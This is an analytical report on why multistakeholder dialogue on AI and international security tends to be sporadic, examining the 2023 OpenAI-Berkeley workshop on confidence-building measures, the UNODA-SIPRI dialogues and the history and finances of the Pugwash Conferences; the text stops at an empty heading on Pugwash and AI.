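# Multistakeholder dialogue on AI and security: why it is sporadic, who organises it, and how it could be sustained

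## Who takes part in these meetings and what makes them regular

In multistakeholder dialogue on AI and security, governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups discuss how artificial intelligence affects relations between states. No participant can impose binding commitments on the others. The talks cover military AI, which is any use of AI by armed forces, including autonomous weapons. They also cover civilian systems that could help someone make a weapon or lead one government to misread another.

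These meetings have become more common since 2023, when OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, ran a workshop and the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the UN General Assembly decided in December 2025 to hold three days of exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to states, companies and civil society groups. Most such meetings still depend on someone choosing to organise them, and complaints that they are sporadic go back to the 2023 workshop.

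### Why governments do not meet alone

The governments that negotiated nuclear arms control owned the weapons they were discussing, but the most capable AI systems mostly belong to companies. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of the Berkeley workshop, concludes that many of the steps that might calm relations between states will have to involve more than governments, because most developers of foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many different tasks) are not government bodies. It also notes that a model's new abilities often come to light only when testers probe it after training. AI developers, meaning companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, usually do that testing first, so diplomats who meet without them have to work from whatever the companies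 have chosen to publish.

Developers who take part also have products to sell. Bruun and colleagues, at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, consider the debate on AI "too easily guided by the powerful states and corporations" that lead its development, and for that reason see a need for scientists in it. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) gives another reason to include scientists. Because AI has a very wide range of uses, a rule about it needs technical detail to be meaningful, and the paper finds that detail consistently missing from current proposals.

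Scientists cannot settle every question that looks technical, though. In UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2025, states argued again over whether "selecting" a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues trace the dispute to states' interests in how many kinds of weapon a future agreement should cover. Engineers can explain what the software does at each step, but they have no special standing on how broad the agreement should be.

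States hold the armed forces and the diplomatic channels, and only they can turn a proposal into an obligation. Civil society groups speak for people who have neither, such as civilians in a war zone. When the UN Secretary-General asked for views on military AI for a report in 2025, he received 31 submissions from states and 18 from the Red Cross, civil society groups, scientists and industry. Seventy-three states had answered a similar call on autonomous weapons a year earlier, which suggests that many governments did not yet have a position on the wider subject of military AI. Some non-state groups are also missing from these consultations. According to Afina and Persi Paoli, parts of the technical community never hear of such calls, and organisations from the Global South often lack the capacity to answer them.

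### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks into tracks, a vocabulary that dates from 1981, when the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "track two diplomacy". Track 1 talks are between officials, as when two governments negotiate a treaty. Track 1.5 talks mix officials, often in a private capacity, with outsiders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that runs such meetings, gives the example of the China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, in which serving officials and officers met think-tank experts and retired officials between 2004 and 2019. Track 2 talks involve only outsiders. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2, and officials later took them over.

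The unofficial tracks are attractive because participants can speak candidly. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), an official who speaks personally can go beyond the government's talking points and suggest an idea to see how the other side reacts. Discussion is sometimes freer still when no officials take part. However, nothing said in these meetings carries official weight.

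The track categories grew out of conflicts between two or more hostile parties, and they fit AI meetings loosely. A UN exchange that admits companies has the mixed attendance of Track 1.5, but the delegates still speak for their governments, as in Track 1. It therefore helps to ask in what capacity participants speak as well as who they are.

Many closed meetings set those terms with the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. Participants may use what they hear, but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor that of anyone else present. If an engineer describes a dangerous failure in her company's model, for example, a diplomat may report the failure to his ministry but may not say who described it or which company she works for.

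Much of the discussion at these meetings is about confidence-building measures, which are steps that lower the risk of states misreading each other, such as a hotline between two heads of government or advance notice of a military exercise. UNODA's *Military CBMs*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes these measures as voluntary by definition, since a government commits only to those it wants. That partly explains their appeal for AI, where few governments are ready to sign a treaty. Calls for them have become frequent in AI governance, according to UNIDIR's *Confidence Building Measures Artificial Intelligence Multilateral Perspective* (2024), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute. UNODA's list of measures includes regular meetings of military officials, so a recurring dialogue can itself build confidence between states, regardless of what it drafts.

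### Mandates, staff and money

Every meeting has a convener, the body that calls it, invites the participants and is responsible for the cost. A university or think tank can convene a meeting on its own initiative. A UN office generally needs a mandate, which the UN Secretary-General, in *Mandate implementation review* (2025), defines as a request or directive for action, set out in the UN Charter or in a resolution or decision of a UN body made up of states. The General Assembly's decision to hold the Geneva exchanges is one such mandate. Companies and civil society groups may lobby for a mandate, but they have no vote on it. The UN General Assembly reaffirmed in *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026) that decisions on mandates belong to member states alone.

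A mandate stays valid until the UN has carried it out or its term ends, unless states decide otherwise, so it can cover a single meeting or several decades of meetings. The Secretary-General reports that more than 85 per cent of active mandates contain no instructions for review or termination, and describes a habit of renewing them by default. New mandates may not last as long, because the Assembly agreed in the 2026 resolution to put review clauses into all of them and encouraged reviews every three to five years. It also promised to call only for meetings that a resolution's objectives require.

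Between meetings, a secretariat of paid staff follows up on the last session and prepares the next one. Several organisations may support a single dialogue, as with the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a body of experts that the Dutch government launched in 2023. A think tank in The Hague serves as its secretariat at the request of the Dutch foreign ministry. The British foreign ministry paid for its series of expert notes, and a research institute in Abu Dhabi hosted one of its meetings. Any of these organisations could withdraw without asking the others.

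Funding for international bodies is either assessed or voluntary. Assessed funding is the dues that member states must pay. Article 17 of the UN Charter, quoted in the UN Committee on Contributions' *Assessments*, requires members to bear the organisation's expenses as apportioned by the General Assembly. The size of a country's economy largely determines its share. Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026) puts the American share of the regular budget at 22 per cent and China's at just over 20. Voluntary funding consists of gifts, which a donor may stop. The UN's human rights office gets roughly 60 per cent of its money from gifts and 40 per cent from the regular budget. In 2023, donors earmarked over 85 per cent of voluntary funding across the UN system for specific purposes.

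Even a forum funded from assessed UN dues is at risk, because governments pay late or do not pay. China settled its 2024 dues in full only on 27 December of that year. In October 2026 an Indian diplomat told the General Assembly's budget committee that members owed $1.46 billion in regular-budget dues, of which one state owed more than 90 per cent, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). The penalty is mild, since a state loses its vote in the General Assembly only when its arrears reach two full years of dues, and Human Rights Watch notes that a small part-payment is enough to avoid this. A mandate does not guarantee new money either. In 2024 more than 15 per cent of General Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", a phrase over four times as common as in 2000. An office given such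 an order has to take staff time from other work.

### What talk can do and where it stops

The simplest use of a dialogue is to share facts with people who need them. A developer can describe how a model failed, and an officer can explain how a military headquarters would interpret that failure in a crisis. Shoker and colleagues think even rivals could do this, because research on making models safe is separate from research on making them more capable, so a laboratory can share its safety research without sharing the rest. The two are not fully separate, however, because a full account of how a model failed will often reveal what it can do.

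Dialogue also lets governments test a proposal before they endorse it, and USIP adds that an unofficial channel can stay open after official talks have broken down. Personal acquaintance is the benefit that takes longest to develop. USIP describes trust as growing within the same group of participants over years. The strongest reason to hold repeated meetings is that a single workshop can spread facts and collect reactions to a draft but will do little to build trust.

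Dialogue does not oblige anyone to act, and participants face no penalty for going home and doing the opposite of what they discussed. For an idea from an unofficial meeting to matter, somebody has to take it to officials, for example through a confidential briefing, a memo or a newspaper article. Specialists call this "transfer". A dialogue also cannot verify what participants claim about their own systems. UNODA lists inspections and outside observers as separate measures, and each state must agree to them. Shoker and colleagues describe states as reluctant to join security agreements that expose much of their own capability, and even more reluctant to limit themselves without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. Dialogue can show what such a guarantee would need to contain but cannot provide one. This may partly explain why many discussions of AI and security are, in the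 judgement of Bruun and colleagues, still at the stage of agreeing terms and listing concerns.

### Seven questions to ask of any forum

The forums in this field differ so much in size and purpose that simply comparing their results would be misleading. Seven questions make the forums easier to compare.

1. Who convenes the meeting, and by what authority? A think tank may invite whom it likes and stop when it likes. A UN office that works under a mandate can do neither.
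2. Who pays, and for how long? If a three-year grant covers the cost, the meetings have a three-year life until someone finds more.
3. Who works between meetings? Without staff, promises made in the room have nobody to chase them.
4. Who attends, and who is missing? Closed meetings make this hard to establish. Even the published proceedings of the 2023 workshop, which list two dozen authors, leave out some participants who preferred to stay anonymous.
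5. Does the meeting end with a date for the next one? A general wish to continue, which most closing statements contain, does not count.
6. What does it produce, and who has to respond? A report to the General Assembly reaches delegates who must at least decide what to do with it. A think tank's paper may reach nobody.
7. What happened when the convener, the host or the funder changed? The Chinese-American nuclear dialogue passed from one American institute, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, to another, the Pacific Forum, and carried on. Many forums have never faced that test, and their record so far says little about how they would fare.

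### Regularity and influence

A forum is regular when its participants can expect the next meeting without anyone having to decide again to hold it. A forum can be regular without being influential, and vice versa. It has influence when someone with the power to act does something differently because of it.

The UN shows that meetings can be regular and still produce little visible result. It supported 27,000 meetings in 2024. The agenda of the General Assembly's seventy-eighth session held 215 items and sub-items that come up every year, and in 2024 about one in five of the annual items led to no resolution or decision. More than half of the resolutions the Assembly has adopted on recurring subjects since 2010 closely repeated the wording of earlier ones. The UN Secretary-General, who published these figures, did not conclude that the repetition was wasted, since repeated discussion can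 keep attention on a problem or prepare a later consensus, and a small change of wording may alter a good deal in practice. This defence is fair, but it could be made for almost any meeting.

A meeting can be influential without being part of a regular series. According to NTI, American and Soviet officials made progress towards negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during a hike near Lake Geneva in 1967. The Oslo talks stopped being an unofficial dialogue because they succeeded, so a forum that stops meeting has not necessarily failed.

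Regularity is far easier to check than influence, because a list of dates is enough. Claims of influence tend to come from the organisers. NTI, for example, reports that governments at the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 adopted many of the ideas from its dialogue on nuclear security. That may well be true, but NTI has an interest in saying so, and officials may have got the same ideas elsewhere. Influence is not much easier to trace in open processes. The UN publishes the views that outsiders submit, but Afina and Persi Paoli find too little information on how far those views shape the final report. The Chatham House Rule makes tracing influence harder in closed meetings, because an official who uses a participant's idea is not allowed to say whose it was. The lack of a documented link is therefore weak evidence that a meeting had no effect. An organiser's claim of success is only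 slightly stronger evidence of influence.

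## The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop of 2023

OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab organised the workshop. The OpenAI team, led by Sarah Shoker, studied how artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) might affect international security, according to Lawfare's short biography, *Sarah Shoker*. The Berkeley lab is a University of California group led by Andrew Reddie, who teaches public policy. Its plans at launch included joint work with UNIDIR on confidence-building measures for military AI, according to *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*, a description by the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge. Shoker and colleagues mention no budget or outside funder in the proceedings, so the hosts probably paid.

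The programme mixed presentations with breakout groups, in which participants designed possible measures for foundation models. The hosts saw a gap in existing diplomacy, because UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, cover only what the forum identifies as a weapon. A model that generates video is not obviously a weapon, yet in March 2022 a fake video of the Ukrainian president telling his soldiers to surrender circulated widely. Confidence-building measures need fewer parties than a treaty does, and governments can adjust them as models improve and discard them more easily. Shoker and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, but it also means that a measure can lapse as soon as one side loses interest.

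### Who took part

The proceedings list 23 authors from ten institutions. Ten authors worked for companies: five for OpenAI, two each for Anthropic and Hugging Face (which hosts openly available models), and one for Microsoft. Seven came from Berkeley and its lab, and six from four research organisations. Over half of the authors came from the two hosts.

None of the ten institutions is a government body, but the hosts report that people from government attended, probably among the participants who stayed anonymous. At least one named author also had a government job. The proceedings list Ritwik Gupta under Berkeley, but Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance's *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists him at a September 2023 event as a deputy director at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

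The author list includes no institution from China or Russia. It is not an exact record of attendance, because people could qualify as authors by writing or by commenting on drafts. Unless some of the anonymous participants represented those countries, the workshop designed measures to reassure rival governments without hearing from one. That is a reasonable way to produce a first draft, but it could not show whether the Chinese or Russian government would find any of the ideas reassuring.

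### The measures

Participants identified six kinds of measure that could apply to foundation models.

- Crisis hotlines would let one government ask another whether a person or a machine had caused a military incident. Participants knew that a hotline fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the American defence secretary.
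- Incident sharing would have developers or governments tell each other when a model fails dangerously or when someone misuses it.
- Model and system cards are documents in which a developer sets out a model's intended uses, its limits and what testers found. Outsiders struggle to check them, since the cards often describe an early version of the model that the public cannot use.
- Provenance records and watermarks would help people to recognise AI-made content and trace its source. Some image watermarks disappear when a user compresses the picture.
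- Joint red teaming, in which people from several organisations probe a model for dangerous behaviour, would go together with table-top exercises, in which they act out a crisis.
- Developers could also share datasets and evaluations, such as collections of requests that a model should refuse. American export rules restrict some scientific information about weapons, and many developers avoid the problem by testing only with uncontrolled material.

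These measures require very different amounts of cooperation. A developer can publish a system card on its own, but a hotline needs two governments that both intend to use it. Incident sharing probably needs the most organisation.

### Why incident sharing needs a permanent office

Public databases of AI incidents existed by 2023, and participants suggested a comparable one for international security, possibly focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. The existing databases consisted mainly of journalists' investigations, so they were likely to miss failures that companies found in private testing. Aviation and healthcare already share reports of accidents and near misses, and armed forces have similar lessons to pass on. In 2017, for example, confusion over new touchscreen controls contributed to a collision that killed ten sailors on the American destroyer USS John S.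 McCain.

The workshop left open what counts as an incident. For example, if testers discover that a new model can help someone design a toxic chemical, the developer has to know whether that is an incident before it can report it. Participants noted that a dangerous new ability may differ from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign run with a model whose abilities are well known. A reporting scheme might need different rules for each.

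The developer must then decide that reporting is worth the risk. A report could expose trade secrets or users' private data, and most of the benefit goes to other people. The developer will want to know who will read the report and what they may do with it. Other industries address these concerns with confidentiality agreements, anonymised data, limits on access and a trusted third party.

Once a report arrives, somebody has to check it, remove names and hazardous details, and decide whom to warn, which could include rival developers, the home government or foreign governments. Later, somebody has to compare it with older reports to see whether several companies have had the same problem. This work is ongoing because developers keep releasing models and testers may report problems at any time. Participants at a workshop can discuss past failures, but they can't process reports that arrive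 after the workshop ends.

Shoker and colleagues accept that some incident sharing could begin with an informal meeting between developers that already know each other. For anything larger, they conclude that the scheme would need funding and a reliable third party with enough staff to take in reports and keep the database accurate. They mention the computer emergency response team, a standing office that handles cyberattacks, as one precedent. OpenAI could not easily have filled this role, since its competitors would have had to report their failures to it, and the workshop did not assign the role to anyone else. In a summary published in September 2023, Shoker and colleagues wrote that all six measures still needed a path to implementation, including timelines, a division of roles between public and private bodies, and staff with clear authority to maintain them.

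### What stood in the way

The proceedings end with three obstacles, one of which is the gap in knowledge between technologists and policymakers. Models improve faster than diplomacy moves, and a government that does not know what companies within its borders have built cannot credibly reassure another government about it. Participants wanted more candid conversations between the two groups, and observed that opportunities for these had "predominantly been sporadic and reliant on the initiative of voluntary contributors", who had to organise time-consuming meetings.

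"Voluntary" here means that nobody had a duty to organise the workshop. Shoker and Reddie presumably still did it as part of their paid work, since Shoker ran a team at OpenAI and Reddie ran a university lab. But if OpenAI had moved Shoker's team to another project in the spring of 2023, no government or UN office could have complained that a meeting was overdue. The remark rests on the organisers' experience of running this workshop, and they do not count or list earlier meetings to support it. The events of the next three years are better evidence that they were right.

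Participants also did not agree on who should coordinate the measures. They suggested new offices inside existing agencies, such as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as well as international institutions that would verify and reward compliance. Two breakout groups independently proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, although the proceedings call that analogy "potentially problematic". A national office could start sooner than an international institution, but a rival state would have little reason to trust it with a damaging report.

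The remaining obstacle was that participants could not tell what would persuade states to join. A country that is behind in AI may expect the measures to set it back further. One proposal was to reward states that accept monitoring, first with access to shared testing facilities, then with access to data, and finally with subsidies for their young companies. Participants doubted that data would attract the United States or China, which already have plenty. The question of what each side gets in return is still being raised. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead for national security strategy urged caution in any American talks with China, advising, "Be very aware of what information you are able to expect in return."

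More frequent conversation would help mainly with the knowledge gap. It might also help participants agree on a coordinator, though they would still have to fund one. It would help least with incentives, because a state that expects to lose from a measure may only become more certain of this as it learns more.

### What became of the organisers

The workshop appears to have been a single event. The annual report of the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance, which has a chapter on the lab, lists four events under the institute's own programme between August 2023 and January 2024, and none is a second workshop with OpenAI. The institute did hold other meetings on AI. It hosted the FBI for three days of workshops on AI, national security and data privacy in August 2023, and held a public panel on AI safeguards in January 2024. The FBI workshops were the first activity under a research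 agreement that the institute and the FBI had signed in April 2023. That agreement gave them a reason to plan further work together, and there is no sign that OpenAI and the lab had anything similar.

The lab also ran crisis exercises for American military and security officials. These resemble the table-top exercises that participants proposed at the 2023 workshop, but they train officials from only one government. The participants had hoped that competitors would play through a crisis together and learn how the other side interprets it.

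Shoker and Miles Brundage, who helped write the proceedings while at OpenAI, have both left the company. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker writes that she led the Geopolitics Team for about three years, then joined two other teams and left in June 2025. She does not say whether the team continued without her, and it is unclear what happened to it. Brundage left in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led and moving its staff to other teams. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he thought he could do more to prepare the world for advanced AI from outside the company. In June 2026 OpenAI recruited Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Ball will work on the company's policy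 for its most advanced AI and on its internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). The Geopolitics Team, by contrast, researched relations between states.

OpenAI's position also changed. Shoker writes that the company had a ban on all military use of its models when she joined in 2021 and dropped it in 2024. When it hosted the workshop in 2023, its rules therefore still kept it out of military work. By July 2026 it had contracts with the Pentagon, under published principles that bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. A defence supplier can still convene a meeting on military risk, but foreign governments have more reason to ask whose interests the meeting serves.

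Shoker's later criticism also casts doubt on the workshop's explanation of the knowledge gap. In 2023 she and her co-authors attributed the gap largely to the different speeds of technology and diplomacy. In 2026 she wrote that AI companies' public policies on military use were deliberately vague, so that their leaders could keep their options open. She presents this as her opinion and relies on public reporting, though she had often given OpenAI feedback on these policies. If she is right, companies benefit from the gap, and inviting them to more meetings may do little to close it.

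### What became of the proposals

Several of the six measures were under way before the workshop published anything, which makes its influence hard to judge. OpenAI had issued a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. An industry coalition that included Adobe and Microsoft had written technical standards for tracing the origin of images and video. The White House had announced in May 2023 that leading developers would submit their models to public red teaming at a hacker conference that August. Shoker and colleagues noted that others were already developing some of their suggestions as consumer protections.

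Some of the measures exist in 2026. Developers still publish system cards, as Anthropic did in June for its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models, and in September the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Either could have happened without the workshop. It is much less certain that anyone has built the international database of security incidents that participants described, run by a trusted third party. No such database is known to have come out of the workshop. The proposals that have fared best are those that a company could carry out alone and had its own reasons to adopt.

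Broader work on confidence-building measures for AI has had a more stable institutional base at UNIDIR, which published a first paper on the subject in 2022 and a longer study in 2024. Nine governments and Microsoft fund the AI work of UNIDIR's security and technology programme. The Berkeley proceedings cite the 2022 paper, so UNIDIR's influence on the workshop is at least as clear as any influence the workshop had at the UN.

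### The UN and SIPRI dialogue of September 2023

On 13 and 14 September 2023, six weeks after OpenAI published the proceedings, UNODA and SIPRI held a similar meeting online with 15 experts from industry, academia, civil society and government. UNODA's *AI experts from around the world connect for a multi-stakeholder dialogue* (2023) states that they met under the Chatham House Rule. They discussed how peaceful civilian research on AI could create risks for international security, how someone might misuse that research, and how aware civilian researchers were of the danger.

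SIPRI called the September 2023 meeting the first of two dialogues and announced that the series would continue into 2024. The European Union paid for it as part of a longer project on responsible innovation in AI. Participants could therefore expect another meeting without anyone having to look for a new sponsor, whereas the Berkeley participants apparently could not.

It is unclear whether the second dialogue took place, but the project continued with a different emphasis. By December 2023 UNODA was reporting on its work with young AI practitioners, and a later public event on educating them drew more than 200 people. The project also held a side event at the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to UNODA, that event closed with a call for ongoing dialogue, a year or more after the organisers had promised a series of dialogues. In 2025 the partners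 held three days of meetings at New York University and UN headquarters. Fonseca's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security* describes a programme about education, awareness and policy for civilian AI.

The EU grant thus supported activity for about two years, and people in the civilian AI community may have learned a good deal from it. But teaching a large and changing audience probably builds less trust than a private discussion among 15 experts. In 2025 UNODA also began a separate set of dialogues, listed in its *Military AI, Peace & Security*, on the use of AI by armed forces, a topic the 2023 experts had largely left aside.

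## The Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs show that unofficial talks on a dangerous technology can outlive the people who start them. The Berkeley workshop and the UNODA and SIPRI dialogues are too recent to show whether they can do the same. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The organisation that grew out of that meeting has held close to 500 meetings, according to *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025). Christiansen works in the Pugwash secretariat and Simonen joined the Pugwash council in 2013, so their book is well informed but sympathetic. Participants speak for themselves, which makes most Pugwash meetings Track 2, although serving officials attend some.

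### How one meeting became a series

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell announced a manifesto from himself and Albert Einstein, which nine other scientists had also signed. It warned that nuclear weapons could wipe out humanity and called on scientists of all political views to meet and discuss the danger. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* recounts that four days later Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, wrote to Russell offering to pay for the meeting at his seaside home in Pugwash.

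Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, sought other funding from wealthy people in several countries but received mostly small contributions and refusals. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis offered to host a conference but, like Eaton, wanted to choose the place. These details come from a literature review by Paul Rubinson, which Karnofsky (2019) summarised for the funder Open Philanthropy in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. According to McMaster University's *The Pugwash Conference*, Rotblat advised Russell in January 1957 to accept Eaton's offer, and a telegram of acceptance went out at once.

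Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came that July. Russell did not attend but sent a recorded message. In *Leo Szilard*, an account he drafted a few weeks later, the physicist Szilard valued the informal conversations, in which a listener might answer with only a frown or a smile. Some scientists disapproved of the enterprise. Nickerson (2013) notes in *Taking a Stand* that not all scientists thought it appropriate to take a public political position.

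Up to this point Pugwash was much like the Berkeley workshop, since a host had paid and nobody was obliged to call a second meeting. By December 1957, however, Rotblat was writing a memo for the first session of a Continuing Committee, a small group in London that took on planning more conferences. A secretary general became the chief executive, responsible for the agenda, the speakers and the list of participants. Rotblat held that post in the 1960s.

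The London committee shared its work with national groups of scientists, often formed inside their country's academy of sciences. These groups raised money and paid for their own members to travel. Pugwash met once or twice a year at first. By the late 1960s it had settled on one annual conference, with several smaller workshops and symposia on particular subjects in between. A specialist in chemical weapons, for example, could then meet foreign counterparts without waiting for the annual conference.

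### Who paid

Eaton liked publicity, wanted to speak at the conferences he funded, and was openly friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In September 1960 a news agency quoted him as saying that the next session of "his" conference would be in Moscow, because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists to the United States. The historian Carola Sachse calls this report the last straw. The three American members of the Continuing Committee reacted most angrily, while the American government took it more calmly. Eaton also received the Lenin Peace Prize that year. The scientists were reluctant to lose his funds, but they eventually rejected him as a sponsor.

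Nobody of similar wealth replaced him. In 1963 the leaders of the American group estimated that they needed $50,000, which Karnofsky converts to about $410,000 in 2019 money. In most years they operated on roughly half that. The group took in $21,000 in 1964 and spent all but $500 of it. In October 1965 it faced $26,450 in upcoming expenses and was about $9,000 short, even counting an expected foundation gift. The Ford Foundation then began to contribute, at one point giving about $20,000 a year, and by the end of March 1966 the group had $45,000 in hand.

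The international body was also short of money. For years the organisers put off setting up a central office because they were not sure they could pay for it. Scientists from remote countries were the most likely to miss a conference because there was no money for their travel. EA Forum's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* quotes Rotblat as saying that Pugwash "was run on a shoestring", and Rubinson found it "almost constantly in danger of insolvency".

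Pugwash survived partly because it cost little to run. Academies and universities paid some of the costs, and scientists gave their time. Because it had several funders, no single donor could close it by withdrawing, but none provided an endowment, which would have kept an office open through a year of poor fundraising.

### The evidence of influence

Christiansen and Simonen credit Pugwash with a background role in many agreements, from the 1963 test ban treaty to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. In a review, Rubinson finds that historians associate Pugwash most closely with two of these, the 1963 treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Rubinson cites people deeply involved in negotiating each treaty who gave Pugwash direct credit.

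In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler explained how such influence might work. He studied an "epistemic community", a network of experts who try to shape policy through shared knowledge. In his account, American specialists developed the theory of arms control, their government adopted it, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union through contacts of the kind that Pugwash provided. One of these ideas was that both sides can be safer if neither builds a missile shield, because a rival that fears losing its ability to retaliate may build more missiles to get through it. A government that had always thought of defence as a good thing would need some persuading of this.

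Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which Rubinson considers the most groundbreaking work on Pugwash, uses Russian archives and interviews to trace Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence. Evangelista concluded that scientists' networks at times gave moderates in Moscow information and arguments that they could not easily have got at home. His evidence is better than the recollections of Western participants because it concerns the government whose policy had to change.

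The 1963 test ban treaty shows how hard it is to establish what effect the Pugwash meetings had. The meetings produced a practical idea for verifying a ban on underground tests, which was to use "black boxes", instruments that would detect nuclear tests from the tremors they cause. But the treaty left underground tests legal, so the most concrete proposal to come out of Pugwash was not needed. If the meetings did help to bring about the treaty, it was probably by making each side better informed about the other's position.

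The evidence is firmer for the Vietnam War. At a Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967, three French scientists, three Americans, two Soviets and Rotblat discussed a formula to stop the war from escalating. Two of the French participants had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader. They reported to Henry Kissinger, and messages began to pass between Washington and Hanoi. The war went on for years, but Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary at the time, later credited these contacts with preparing the ground for the peace negotiations in Paris. He also became a frequent guest at Pugwash, which may have biased him in its favour, but he knew what messages had reached Washington.

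The main evidence of Pugwash's influence in the 1980s comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in turning him against nuclear weapons. Two of his advisers, Georgii Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov, had links to the conferences. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits the wider antinuclear movement, of which Pugwash was one part.

Sceptics argue that the superpowers signed agreements when their interests or American military pressure pushed them to, and that the scientists would have achieved nothing without that. Pugwash's supporters acknowledge that its influence is also hard to isolate. Other groups held similar meetings during the Cold War, often with the same participants, so an adviser who changed his mind after a Pugwash conference may have heard the argument elsewhere. Christiansen and Simonen themselves write of a "modest impact on world politics"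 and call judgements of success subjective. There is good evidence that Pugwash carried ideas to people close to power in Moscow, but much weaker evidence that any treaty would have failed without it.

### Soviet participants and their government

Anticommunists in the United States attacked Pugwash from early on, partly because they believed Soviet participants said what their state told them to say. The 1957 Soviet delegation gave some grounds for suspicion. According to Scientific Russia, it included three scientists and Vladimir Pavlichenko, an official in the governing body of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A Soviet citizen could also hardly have travelled to Canada to discuss nuclear weapons without official approval.

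Pugwash claimed that science stood above national loyalty. Historians quoted by Christiansen and Simonen say its leaders mostly knew that this ideal was unattainable. The leaders still found it useful because it gave scientists from hostile countries a respectable reason to meet. Rotblat said that the meetings were never purely academic, because most participants could reach policymakers and many advised governments.

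That is the basis of the usual reply to the charge. An independent Soviet physicist could have given an honest opinion of missile defence, but he could not have said what Moscow would accept. A participant with instructions could hint at it and report home what the Americans had said in the corridor. The Americans had difficulty telling a participant's private view from propaganda or a proposal his government was testing. Repeated meetings helped because the Americans could compare what he had said one year with what his government did the next.

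Other states besides the Soviet Union were also involved in Pugwash. The Indian group has always been close to its country's establishment. Pervez Hoodbhoy, a Pakistani physicist, recalls that the chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission asked him to join because India already had people in Pugwash.

### Weak periods and present finances

The end of the Cold War took away the organisation's central purpose. In the 1990s its workshops covered subjects from the Balkans to humanitarian intervention. After 2002 a new secretary general, the Italian physicist Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, shifted the emphasis to conflicts in the Middle East and South Asia. Some older members felt he was neglecting East-West nuclear arms control. A planned series on intervention became one on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, which American foundations were increasingly keen to fund.

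The numbering of the main conferences shows a sharper decline in frequency than the organisation's histories suggest. Pugwash had averaged more than one a year up to the 51st, which took place in March 2002 after visa and travel problems delayed it. The 59th was held in July 2011 (Pugwash, 2014) and the 63rd in Hiroshima in November 2025, an average gap of about three and a half years. Workshops continued in between, so the network stayed active although its best-known event became irregular.

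Much also came to depend on Cotta-Ramusino, who stayed for 22 years and kept up his contacts by telephone, text message and email. Most of these exchanges never reached the archive. Christiansen and Simonen began their interviews after noticing in 2022 how old he and his generation of members had become. Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist, took over as secretary general in January 2025. Pugwash's *Announcing Karen Hallberg as the next Secretary General* (2024) notes that she had sat on the council since 2002. This standing governing body therefore had a successor ready who knew the work.

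After almost seventy years, Pugwash still has to ask donors for its running costs. Its charter of April 2026 lists its sources of money as national and regional groups, grants from governments and foundations, individual donations and help in kind, but gives no amounts (Pugwash, 2026). A separate foundation in Geneva helps to raise funds. The groups are active in more than thirty countries and regions. Pugwash shows signs of modest growth. In June 2026 it announced the first holder of a fellowship, supported by the Carnegie foundation, on the effects of nuclear war and disruptive technologies. It has also announced two new members of its secretariat.

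### Pugwash and AI in 2025 and 2026

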